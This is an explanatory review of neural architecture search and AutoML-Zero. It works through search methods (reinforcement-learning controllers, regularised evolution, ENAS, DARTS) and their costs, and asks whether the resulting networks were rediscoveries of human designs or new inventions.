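# Neural architecture search and AutoML-Zero: what automated searches rediscovered and what they invented

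## What are architecture search and AutoML-Zero, and what counts as a rediscovery?

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a computer program to choose which layers a neural network has and how they connect. It is part of automated machine learning (AutoML), a field that tries to automate parts of machine learning research. Most NAS programs assemble networks from layers that people designed. *AutoML-Zero*, by four Google researchers (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), instead evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector.

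Both kinds of search have found designs that beat human ones on some tests. It is harder to tell whether they have found new ideas, because much of their output resembles earlier published work. Judging whether a design is new takes some knowledge of what a network contains.

### A small neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a tiny network might receive the inputs $x$ = (1, 2) and be expected to output 1. Its first layer is a table of weights $W$ with two rows, (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.25). Multiplying each row by the inputs and adding up gives 1.5 and −0.5. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative values into zero, which leaves the "hidden" values $h$ = (1.5, 0). The second layer has weights $v$ = (0.4, 0.3) and combines the hidden values into a prediction, 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6. In symbols,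 the network computes $v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. Without the ReLU, a single layer could do the work of both, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The right answer was 1, so the error $e$ is 0.4. Gradient descent is the standard way to shrink it: work out how the error would respond to a slight change in each weight (the gradient), then move every weight a small step in the direction that helps. Backpropagation is an efficient way to get all those gradients, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output layer to the first. If the quantity to reduce is half the squared error, the updates for this network are

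$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, e\, h, \qquad W \leftarrow W + \eta\, e\, (v \odot g)\, x^{\top}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, $g$ is 1 for a hidden value that passed the ReLU and 0 for one that did not, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The second update uses the old $v$. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the weight 0.4 becomes 0.46, the first row of $W$ becomes (0.516, 0.532), and the prediction rises from 0.6 to about 0.73. Training a network means repeating these updates over many examples.

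Larger networks add parts such as convolutions and skip connections. A convolution, used mostly for images, slides one small block of weights (3 × 3, say) across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a pattern learned in one corner can be detected in the others. A skip connection carries an earlier layer's output past the layers in between. Adding the inputs of the tiny network to its hidden values, for instance, would give (2.5, 2) instead of (1.5, 0). *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes the general case as a function that combines the outputs of all earlier layers. Residual networks, a well-known human design from 2016, add those outputs, and DenseNets, from 2017, concatenate them.

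Attention can be applied, for example, to a sentence in which each word is represented by a list of numbers. For each word, the layer scores how relevant every word in the sentence is, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the words' lists using those shares as weights. The shares change with the sentence, unlike $W$, which is fixed after training.

Three benchmarks come up often. CIFAR-10 measures how often a network puts tiny colour photographs into the right one of ten classes. ImageNet does the same with larger photographs and usually a thousand classes. Penn Treebank measures how well a network predicts the next word in a collection of mostly newspaper text.

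### The parts of an automated search

Elsken and colleagues divide NAS into three parts, and the division works for other automated searches too:

- The **search space** is the set of all designs that the search could in principle return.
- The **search method** is the rule that decides which design to try next. It can be as simple as drawing at random.
- The **evaluation** gives each design a score, often on a small, cheap proxy task, because training every candidate in full costs too much.

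A later survey, White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, puts the whole problem in one line:

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand side finds the weights $w$ with which a design $a$ does best on the training data. The left-hand side picks, from all designs in the space $A$, the one whose trained version has the smallest loss (the measure of error) on data held back from training. In most modern NAS, people fix the method for the right-hand side in advance and train every candidate by gradient descent, so the search cannot rediscover gradient descent. AutoML-Zero searches for the training method too, since each program it evolves has one part that predicts and another that learns.

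White and colleagues point out that the three-way split breaks down for "one-shot" methods, which train a single large network containing many candidate designs, so searching and scoring happen together.

People define the space of possible designs, pick the search method, and choose the tasks and the score. The computer then selects a design from that space. The main concern for novelty is how people define the space. Elsken and colleagues warn that building prior knowledge into it makes the search easier but also introduces human bias, which may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond what people know. According to White and colleagues, most popular spaces were heavily inspired by the best manual designs of their day. In a blog post about their system, AutoML-Zero, Real and Liang (2020) compare searching such spaces to building a house from prefabricated rooms. Using bricks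 and mortar instead allows more kinds of house, but there are far more combinations to try.

### Rediscovery, variant, new mechanism

Automated searches produce three kinds of result, and AutoML-Zero has an example of each. A *rediscovery* is a mechanism people had already published. A *variant* combines or adjusts known mechanisms in a way nobody had published. A *new mechanism* has no known counterpart published earlier.

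Real and colleagues ran one search on tasks whose answers came from random two-layer networks. The resulting program computes $v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, the formula of the tiny network above, and learns by almost the same updates. They labelled it "rediscovered". The textbook update for the second layer uses the hidden values $h$, while the evolved code uses the zeros and ones of $g$. In the tiny network, this would change the weight of 0.4 to 0.44 instead of 0.46. The prediction still improves, and it would be odd to call the shortcut a new idea, so "rediscovery" has to allow for small differences in the details.

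The best image classifier from the same project is an example of a variant, though a minimal one. It makes its final predictions with the sum of all the weight matrices it passed through during training, while earlier published methods used the average. As Real and colleagues note, the difference doesn't affect accuracy, because in this algorithm summing only scales up the output and doesn't change the predicted class.

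The candidate for a new mechanism is a learning rate that a program sets from the mean of its own weight matrix. It appeared in 24 of 30 runs when the task had ten image classes, and in none of the 30 control runs. Real and colleagues name no earlier counterpart for it and write that they do not know the reason for it. Real and Liang wrote of the project as a whole in July 2020, "We have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

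A weakness of the scheme is that a person must recognise the counterpart. Evolved code is messy, so Real and colleagues first stripped out redundant instructions. In their experiments on adapting the small network to different tasks, they then looked for snippets that recurred across independent runs, and tested these by deleting them or inserting them into simpler algorithms. Someone who knows the literature will spot a familiar technique in such code fairly quickly, but can easily mistake an unfamiliar one for clutter, especially if it turned up only once. Counts of rediscoveries are therefore more trustworthy than counts of new mechanisms.

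Readers can also make the opposite error and think a result is new because they have missed the precedent. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) described a machine-chosen recurrent network (one that reads a sequence item by item) and listed a multiplicative combination of signals among its "notable new elements". A few lines later they added that human designers had recently suggested a simpler form, so the combination is a variant by the definitions above.

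### From evolved learning rules to research agents

Searches of this kind are much older than the current interest in them. An early example, small enough to examine in full, is David Chalmers's *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), which evolved learning rules for single-layer networks. The search space contained every rule in which the change to a weight is a weighted sum of ten terms: the weight, its input, the output, the target, and the six products of pairs of these. A string of 35 bits encoded the coefficients. A genetic algorithm kept 40 strings and copied, crossed and mutated them for 1,000 generations. It scored each rule by how well networks with random starting weights learned 20 simple yes-or-no tasks.

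In perhaps a fifth of the runs, the search arrived at the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to its input times the error. People had known this rule for decades, so these runs count as clean rediscoveries, thirty years before AutoML-Zero. Backpropagation generalises the rule to networks with several layers. Two of the ten runs that Chalmers lists in detail ended in slight variants of the rule, which subtract a constant from the input first. One of these scored 98.3%, against 98.0% for the delta rule itself.

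Chalmers acknowledged that he had designed the space to be able to express the delta rule. Of the roughly 34 billion possible strings in his encoding, 23,040 encode the delta rule at some learning rate, or about one in 1.5 million. A run tested about 40,000 strings, so random sampling would have found the rule in about 3% of runs. Evolution did several times better, but in a space that made the rule easy to find. Chalmers also expected harder targets to be a problem. He wrote that evolving backpropagation this way would take either a highly complex encoding or a simple one designed in advance to allow it.

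Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier used genetic programming, which evolves whole formulas, so that the form of the learning rule could vary along with its coefficients. Their 1994 paper, *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, reports a rule that outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks. A bibliographer's note on the paper describes the rule as like backpropagation but with the differential cubed, which would make it a variant.

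Radi and Poli objected, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, that the search had received only the ingredients needed to rediscover backpropagation. Their own search, in 1999, dropped one of those ingredients, the derivative of the neuron's output function, but still gave the hidden layers an error signal passed back from the layer above. They applied it to networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, where backpropagation fails because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The best result used the delta rule for the output layer and an unfamiliar rule for the hidden layer. On a standard toy problem, it needed an average of 15.8 passes through the data, compared with 25.9 for a fast form of backpropagation on an equivalent smooth network. Radi and Poli wrote that the literature contained no rule for training such networks, although Rodney Winter and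 Bernard Widrow had published one, Madaline Rule II, in 1988. That rule works differently, so the evolved rule may still have been new, but a claim of novelty depends heavily on how well the people making it know the earlier literature.

Other researchers evolved the structure of networks, a line of work that Elsken and colleagues trace back to 1989. The best-known method is NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002 in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. NEAT starts from minimal networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation, while also evolving the weights. A new neuron usually makes a network worse until its weights have adjusted, so NEAT groups similar networks into species and has new networks compete mainly within their own species. On a pole-balancing task, NEAT was five times faster than a strong method with a fixed structure.

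NAS became a mainstream topic only after 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others, using 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. AutoML-Zero followed in 2020 and returned to the search for learning algorithms, which Real and Liang say researchers had not revisited much since the early 1990s. The newest searches, from 2025 and 2026, use research agents, which are language models that propose, code, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. In March 2026, *Autoresearch* (swyx, 2026) described an agent that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had set to work on the training code of a small language model. The newsletter called this the year's "AutoML moment" and reported that about 700 changes yielded some 20 improvements and cut training time by around 11%.

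AutoML's stated aim was always to automate research, and the stakes have since grown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research is on its way to being automated from end to end. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that leading companies already use their own models to help build better ones. Some observers see this as the start of a feedback loop, while others see the models as ordinary tools, much like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data on automation will settle the disagreement.

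Over years of published work on NAS and AutoML-Zero, programs did a limited part of a researcher's job. The earlier human work is also in print, so anyone can compare the two. Toner and colleagues cite a small study that divides AI research into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. A classic architecture search proposes candidates from a fixed menu, runs the experiments and ranks the scores, while people do nearly everything else, including reading papers. A research agent can read papers too, which gives it a way to avoid repeating old inventions but also makes them easier to copy.

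## How does a program search for a neural network architecture?

A program can only search among networks it can represent, so every method for neural architecture search starts by describing a network as a list of choices. Five methods from 2016 to 2018 set the pattern for later work. Over those two years, the computation needed for a search fell from 800 graphics processors (GPUs) running for weeks to one GPU running for a few days or less.

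### A controller that learns from rewards

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, called the controller, to generate descriptions of others. The controller is a small recurrent network that outputs one item at a time, with each item feeding into the next. For a convolutional layer, the items are the height, width and number of its filters (the sliding blocks of weights). Heights and widths could be 1, 3, 5 or 7, and a layer could have 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which makes 64 possible settings per layer. The controller also outputs a probability of connecting each pair of layers. A network of 15 layers has 105 pairs, so there are 64¹⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵ possible descriptions, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸.

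The program builds the "child" network that a description specifies and trains it by gradient descent for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. It then measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images and cubes that accuracy to get the reward $R$.

Gradient descent cannot improve the controller directly, because the reward is not a smooth function of the controller's weights $\theta$. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992 that needs only the rewards and the probabilities the controller gave to its own choices. In its simplest form, the update is

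$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

where $m$ is the number of child networks in a batch, $a_t$ is item $t$ in the description of child $k$, and $b$ is a moving average of earlier results.

Suppose the controller gives each of the four filter heights a probability of 0.25 and picks 5. The child network reaches an accuracy of 92%, for a reward of 0.779, while $b$ is 0.729, the reward for 90%. Because the reward is higher than $b$, the update makes 5 more likely. With a step size of 1, applied directly to the four scores behind the probabilities, the chance of picking 5 rises from 0.25 to about 0.26. An accuracy of 88% would have lowered it from 0.25 to 0.24. The same update also makes every other choice in the description more likely, including any that made the network worse. The signal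 is therefore very noisy, and the controller needs thousands of child networks to identify the helpful choices.

Zoph and Le kept the network with the best validation accuracy out of 12,800 trained. They also made some design choices by hand, before and after the search. For their most accurate image network, they allowed pooling layers, which shrink the image, only at layers 13 and 24. They had the controller describe 13 units of three layers each to keep the search space manageable. After the search, they tuned the learning rate and other training settings and added 40 filters to every layer.

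The same method can design the repeating unit of a recurrent network. The controller fills in a fixed tree, choosing at each node whether to add or multiply two signals and which of four functions to apply to the result. These choices allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, of which the search could try 15,000.

The image search ran on 800 GPUs at once. Zoph and Le's paper does not state how long it ran. White and colleagues give two weeks, but a follow-up paper that Zoph and Le co-wrote gives 28 days. At 28 days, the search would have used 22,400 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day), or 1.75 GPU-days for each child network.

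### Searching for a cell instead of a network

That follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), kept the controller but had it design less. Successful human designs such as Inception and ResNet repeat a small block many times, so the controller designed only the blocks, called cells, and people decided how to stack copies of them. The two kinds are a normal cell, which preserves the image's height and width, and a reduction cell, which halves them. All copies of a cell have the same structure but learn their own weights.

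A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it. The controller then adds five blocks, making five choices for each:

- two signals, from the cell's inputs or from earlier blocks
- an op to apply to each of the two signals
- a way to combine the results, by adding or concatenating them.

Any signals left unused at the end are concatenated into the cell's output. Specifying two cells takes 50 choices in total. There were 13 operations to choose from, including convolutions of several shapes, pooling, and the identity, which passes a signal on unchanged and so allows skip connections. Zoph and colleagues picked these operations because they were common in the literature on convolutional networks. White and colleagues put the size of this search space, called NASNet, at 10³⁵ architectures.

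The search trained 20,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each. Zoph and colleagues then trained the top 250 fully to find the best. For the larger images in ImageNet, they stacked more copies of the winning cell, gave them more filters and trained the weights from scratch, without searching again. CIFAR-10 could serve as a proxy task for ImageNet only because a cell is defined independently of the network's depth and the image size.

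Zoph and colleagues report using 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. They estimate that their procedure was about seven times as efficient as the 2016 search, after allowing for their newer GPUs. But White and colleagues point out that limiting the search to a cell makes highly novel architectures hard to find.

### Regularised evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, took over the NASNet space, with eight ops, and replaced the controller with a much simpler search method. (Esteban Real later led the AutoML-Zero project with Chen Liang.) The program fills a population with 100 random architectures, trains them all, and then repeats four steps:

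1. Draw 25 members of the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent. Evolutionary computing calls this a tournament.
2. Copy the parent's architecture and mutate the copy.
3. Train the resulting child, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest member, however accurate it is.

A mutation usually either reconnects one input of one block to a different signal or swaps one op for another from the list. In 5% of cases, it changes nothing, and the program trains the same architecture again. After training 20,000 networks, the search returns the most accurate one, even if it has already removed that network.

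Step 4 is unusual because it removes the oldest network. A common alternative is to remove the worst member of each tournament, but that handles luck badly. The same architecture can score differently each time it is trained, so the top member of the population may just have been lucky. Drawing 25 times from 100, with repeats allowed, gives that member a 22% chance of entering any one tournament, and it wins every tournament it enters. If the program only removes losers, a lucky network can keep producing offspring until something beats its score, potentially thousands over a full search. Removing the oldest instead eliminates the network after 100 rounds and about 22 children. Its design then survives only through descendants that did well in their own training.

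Real and colleagues tested the removal rule in five small settings that varied in dataset and search space. Removing the oldest gave significantly better results in all but one, which had very short runs. They also built a toy problem in which the program had to evolve a string of zeros using only a noisy score. The two rules did about equally well on short strings, and removing the oldest did better on longer ones. This fits the explanation about luck, though Real and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

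They then ran evolution and the controller five times each, in the same search space and with the same code and hardware. Evolution improved faster at first, but by 20,000 networks the two had reached similar accuracy, so evolution helps most when a search has to stop early. It is also easier to set up because it doesn't require training a second neural network. According to White and colleagues, controllers later fell out of favour after losing direct comparisons to evolution and to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to pick the next candidate.

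The evolutionary search used 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days. The NASNet search used 2,000 GPU-days for the same number of networks, but this difference is weak evidence about which algorithm is more efficient, because Real and colleagues used older GPUs, trained each network for 25 epochs instead of 20, and stacked more cells. They also warn against comparing methods across papers, since a method may look fast only because its search space is small.

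### One set of weights for all candidates

All three searches trained thousands of networks, kept one number from each and discarded the weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) identified this as the bottleneck and introduced ENAS, a method that reuses the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes it as the first NAS work to explicitly propose such sharing.

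ENAS starts from one large graph that contains every operation at every position where the search space allows it. Each candidate network is a part of this graph. All candidates that include the same operation at the same position share and update one set of weights for it. If one candidate trains a 3 × 3 convolution at layer 4, the next candidate with that convolution at layer 4 continues training the same weights.

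Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller samples candidates while gradient descent improves the shared weights over a full pass through the training data. In the second, the shared weights stay fixed and the controller learns by REINFORCE, with accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward, so scoring a candidate takes one quick test instead of a training run. Finally, the program samples several candidates, picks the one that scores best with the shared weights, and trains it from scratch.

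On a single GPU, this took 0.45 days for a search over cells and 0.32 days for a search over whole networks.

Sharing weights makes the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and that no single architecture can reach its best performance because its weights also have to serve all the others. A design that needs unusual weights may therefore look worse during the search than it would after training on its own.

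### DARTS: turning the choice into a blend

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, also shared weights, but got rid of the controller. The name stands for differentiable architecture search. Instead of choosing one op for a connection, the program applies all of them and takes a weighted average:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o \in O}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

Here $x$ is the signal on the connection, $O$ is the set of available operations, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable score for each operation. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to one. DARTS has eight options per connection, including "zero", which means no connection. All scores start at 0, so each option has a share of 12.5%. If one score rises to 1 while the others stay at 0, its share grows to 28% and the others drop to about 10% each.

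A blend can change gradually, so gradient descent can now adjust the architecture as well as the weights. The problem is still the two-level one from the previous section, with the scores $\alpha$ in place of the design $a$: find the $\alpha$ whose fully trained weights do best on validation data. Solving it exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS takes a single training step instead, and follows the gradient

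$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w-\xi\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\,\alpha\big)$$

The expression inside the brackets estimates the values the weights $w$ would have after one step of size $\xi$ on the training data. The program alternates between updating $\alpha$ on one half of the CIFAR-10 training images and updating $w$ on the other half.

A toy problem from Liu and colleagues shows why looking one step ahead matters. It has one weight $w$ and one architecture score $\alpha$, with $L_{\text{train}} = (w-\alpha)^2$ and $L_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. Training pulls $w$ towards $\alpha$. Substituting $w = \alpha$ turns the validation loss into $(\alpha-1)^2$, so the best score is $\alpha = 1$. Without the lookahead ($\xi = 0$), the program treats $w$ as fixed and computes a slope of $w - 2$, so it settles at $\alpha = w = 2$, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. With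 the lookahead, it settles at $\alpha = 2/(1+2\xi)$, which equals 1 when $\xi = 0.5$ and lies between 1 and 2 for smaller steps. In a real network nobody knows the ideal $\xi$, and Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that the method converges. In their experiments, the lookahead led to better cells but took more than twice as long.

When the search ends, the program has to turn the blend back into an ordinary cell. It compares the ops' shares, leaving out "zero", and keeps each node's two strongest inputs, with one op for each. It then discards the weights from the search and trains new ones for the final network. The search optimised and tested only blends, not this network, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) lists more than a dozen later variants of DARTS, many of which try to make it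 more stable. One stops the search early, partly to keep the cells from filling up with skip connections.

A DARTS run takes a day on one GPU. Liu and colleagues ran it four times, so the search took 4 GPU-days. Picking the best of the four cells took another day and training the final network took 1.5 days, for a total of 6.5 GPU-days.

### Counting the DARTS cells

The DARTS space is regular enough to count by hand. A cell has two inputs and four inner nodes, and each node in the final cell adds up two signals from earlier in the cell. It applies one of seven ops to each signal, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 ways to pick the ops. The number of ways to pick the signals grows from node to node:

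| Inner node | Earlier signals available | Possible pairs | Ways to pick two ops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 49 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 49 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 49 |

Multiplying everything gives

$$(1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10) \times 49^4 = 180 \times 5{,}764{,}801 \approx 1.04 \times 10^9$$

This matches Liu and colleagues' figure of about 10⁹. The search designs a normal cell and a reduction cell together, so the number of complete designs is about 10¹⁸. Some of these designs are the same network with its nodes in a different order, so the number of distinct networks is somewhat lower.

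All these designs use the same seven ops:

- separable convolutions, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, which filter each feature map (the output of one filter) separately and then mix the results
- dilated separable convolutions, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, which spread their weights out to cover a larger area
- 3 × 3 max pooling and 3 × 3 average pooling, which take the largest or the average value in each small patch
- the identity.

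People had designed all seven ops before the search began. No setting of $\alpha$ can produce an eighth op, a node with three inputs in the final cell, or a different way of stacking the cells. Specifying one of the billion possible cells takes only 30 bits, fewer than the 35 needed to specify one of Chalmers's learning rules from 1990.

### Where the savings came from

The table lists the cost of each search on CIFAR-10, without the training of the final network.

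| Search | What it designs | Networks trained separately | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | whole network | 12,800 | 800 GPUs, up to 28 days | up to 22,400 |
| Zoph and colleagues | cells | 20,000 | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 |
| Real and colleagues | cells | 20,000 | 450 GPUs, 7 days | 3,150 |
| Pham and colleagues | whole network | none | 1 GPU | 0.32 |
| Pham and colleagues | cells | none | 1 GPU | 0.45 |
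| Liu and colleagues | cells | none | 1 GPU, four 1-day runs | 4 |

Narrowing the space to cells accounts for only a small part of the fall in computation. Going from whole networks to cells cut GPU time by a factor of 11, or about 7 after allowing for faster GPUs. But the cell search also trained more networks, and trained each for 20 epochs instead of 50. After adjusting for both differences, each network took about a quarter as much computation as before, or about half if the 2016 search really took two weeks. The most likely reason is that a cell can be tested in a short stack and enlarged later. The drop in the number of possible designs, from 10⁵⁸ to 10³⁵, has little to do with it, because 20,000 networks are a tiny fraction of either number.

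Weight sharing saved far more compute. Within cell spaces, it cut the search from 2,000 GPU-days to 4 or less, a factor of at least 500. The two ENAS searches also suggest that these savings didn't depend on narrowing the space, since the search over whole networks took slightly less compute than the one over cells. The test is imperfect because Pham and colleagues used a different whole-network space from Zoph and Le's. Theirs had 12 layers with a choice of six ops at each, though it was still large, at 1.6 × 10²⁹ designs.

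Cells did greatly reduce the computation needed for ImageNet, but the table doesn't show this because none of its searches ran on that dataset. One pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million images, at 299 × 299 pixels, involves about 2,000 times as many pixels as a pass through CIFAR-10. Researchers avoided this extra computation during the search by designing a cell on CIFAR-10 and stacking copies of it for ImageNet, assuming that a good cell for one dataset would also be good for the other.

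These figures exclude the work of setting up the search. Zoph and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to find a space that worked well, and Real and colleagues tried five settings for evolution and eight for the controller before their main comparison. Later searches reused these choices without repeating that work. DARTS, for example, uses the NASNet space's overall layout of stacked cells and its practice of applying each separable convolution twice.

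Newer methods further reduce the computation needed for scoring. Shukla and colleagues describe "zero-cost" proxies, which estimate how well a network will perform from measurements taken before any training. They also describe searches in which a language model guides the choice of candidates.

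## What did architecture search find, and what had people already invented?

Between 2015 and 2021, architecture searches at Google produced a series of networks that beat the best human designs on some benchmark, usually by a small margin. All of them were new arrangements of published parts, which were often only a year or two old. Several of the networks were also larger or better trained than the human designs they beat, so those comparisons don't show how much the arrangement itself helped.

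### Recurrent networks and the forget gate

The earliest of these searches tried to improve on the long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. An LSTM carries a memory $c$ from one item of a sequence to the next:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot j_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, and the second term adds new content. Critics called this structure ad hoc, so Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, tested whether a much better one existed. Their program started from the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler human design from 2014, and mutated them. It tried 10,000 architectures, of which about 1,000 passed a short memory test and went on to harder tasks: adding and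 subtracting numbers digit by digit, predicting characters in artificial XML code, and predicting words in Penn Treebank.

The three best designs all resemble the GRU. One of them, MUT1, computes its next state $h$ as

$$h_{t+1} = z \odot \tanh\big(W(r \odot h_t) + \tanh(x_t) + b\big) + (1-z) \odot h_t$$

This is the GRU's formula with two changes. The gate $z$, which sets the mix of old and new, depends only on the current input $x_t$, not on the previous state. The input enters through a fixed function instead of a table of weights. In the 2015 tests, MUT1 predicted 92.1% of characters correctly on the arithmetic task, against 89.6% for the GRU and 89.2% for the LSTM.

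MUT1 had no such lead on language. Language models are usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 80 means the network's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 80 equally likely words, so lower is better. With dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, the LSTM reached 81.4 and MUT1 reached 94.6. Jozefowicz and colleagues found no design that beat both human ones in all conditions. They wrote that the main criticism of their work was that the search had not found designs "significantly different from their parents".

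Their most useful result was that an LSTM works better with a constant of 1 added inside its forget gate. People usually start training an LSTM with small random weights, which puts the forget gate at about 0.5. The memory then halves at every step, and only 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. Adding the constant raises the gate's starting value to 0.73, so about 4% remains. With this change, the LSTM's perplexity fell from 81.4 to 79.8, better than any design the search found. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins had already recommended the change in 2000, in the paper that introduced the forget gate. Jozefowicz and colleagues credited them and repeated the advice because many practitioners didn't know it. They tested the change by hand, since none of the search program's mutations altered a gate's starting value.

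### An image network and a recurrent cell

Zoph and Le's best image network, from 2016, had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10. Two versions of the human-designed DenseNet had error rates of 3.74% and 3.46%. The second version used 1 × 1 convolutions to save weights and their network did not, so Zoph and Le call that comparison inexact.

The sizes of the three networks matter more than their ranking. The searched network reached an error of 3.65% only after people widened its layers by hand, which brought it to 37 million weights, while the two DenseNets had 27 and 26 million. Before that, it had 7.1 million weights and an error of 4.47%. A human-designed DenseNet of about the same size, with 7.0 million weights, did better, with an error of 4.10%.

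The main thing the program could choose was which layers to connect. Its networks concatenate the outputs of earlier layers, as DenseNet does. In a smaller 15-layer network from the same project, removing all skip connections raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%. Connecting every layer to every later one, which is DenseNet's rule, gave 5.56%. The program's selection beat that rule by 0.06 percentage points, a difference that could easily be training noise.

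The recurrent cell from the same project has a better claim to being an invention. In 2016 it reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, against 66.0 for the best human design, the recurrent highway network. Part of that lead came from size (54 million weights against 24 million), but a version with 25 million still scored 64.0. Zoph and Le had built an LSTM-style memory into every candidate, and the winning cell starts much like an LSTM, computing several weighted sums of the current input and the previous output.

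The cell also worked outside the task it was found on. Zoph and Le substituted it for the LSTM in Google's translation system, without retuning anything, and gained 0.5 BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures a machine translation's overlap with human ones. They added the cell to TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, as NASCell. But in 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom gave the searched cell, the highway network and the LSTM the same thorough automatic tuning, and the twenty-year-old LSTM performed best.

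### NASNet and AmoebaNet

The cell search of 2017 produced NASNet, which scored 82.7% on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% for the best published human design. Zoph and colleagues note that an unpublished human design, the squeeze-and-excitation network, had also reached 82.7%, though it needed far more computation.

On CIFAR-10, NASNet's error of 2.40% beat the human record of 2.56%. Both figures depend on cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image. Without it, NASNet's error was 2.97%, higher than the 2.86% of Shake-Shake, a human design of about the same size. NASNet also relied on ScheduledDropPath, a training technique Zoph and colleagues devised for it that switches off random paths through the cell increasingly often during training. Real and colleagues later put the technique's contribution at 0.3 points on ImageNet.

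The winning cell consists largely of separable convolutions in parallel branches. People had already used parallel branches in Inception and separable convolutions in Xception and MobileNet. The search also placed skip connections inside the cell, and accuracy did not improve when people added residual connections between cells. The search had used skip connections well, but it could use them only because its list of operations included the identity.

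In 2018, regularised evolution found AmoebaNet in the same search space. It scored 82.8% on ImageNet at NASNet's size. Real and colleagues then enlarged it to 469 million weights and reached 83.9%, a record. The largest human-designed network they listed had 92 million weights. They suggested that other networks might also benefit from being that large but had not managed to test this, so it is unclear how much of the record result came from the architecture and how much from its size.

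Real and colleagues also looked for patterns in the cells that evolution selected, which few other projects did. In the final populations, the number of branches feeding directly into a cell's output was three standard deviations above the average for random cells. They trained further networks and confirmed that accuracy rises with this number. The human designers of ResNeXt had already found the same thing, so the search rediscovered a design rule rather than a mechanism.

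### Networks for phones

Compared with human designers, searches did best on networks that have to be small and fast. In 2017, a mobile version of NASNet scored 74.0% on ImageNet, while the hand-designed MobileNet scored 70.6% with about the same number of arithmetic operations. But NASNet was slower on a phone, taking 183 milliseconds per image versus 113 for MobileNet.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, therefore ran every candidate on a Pixel phone and rewarded speed directly:

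$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{time}}{75\ \text{ms}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

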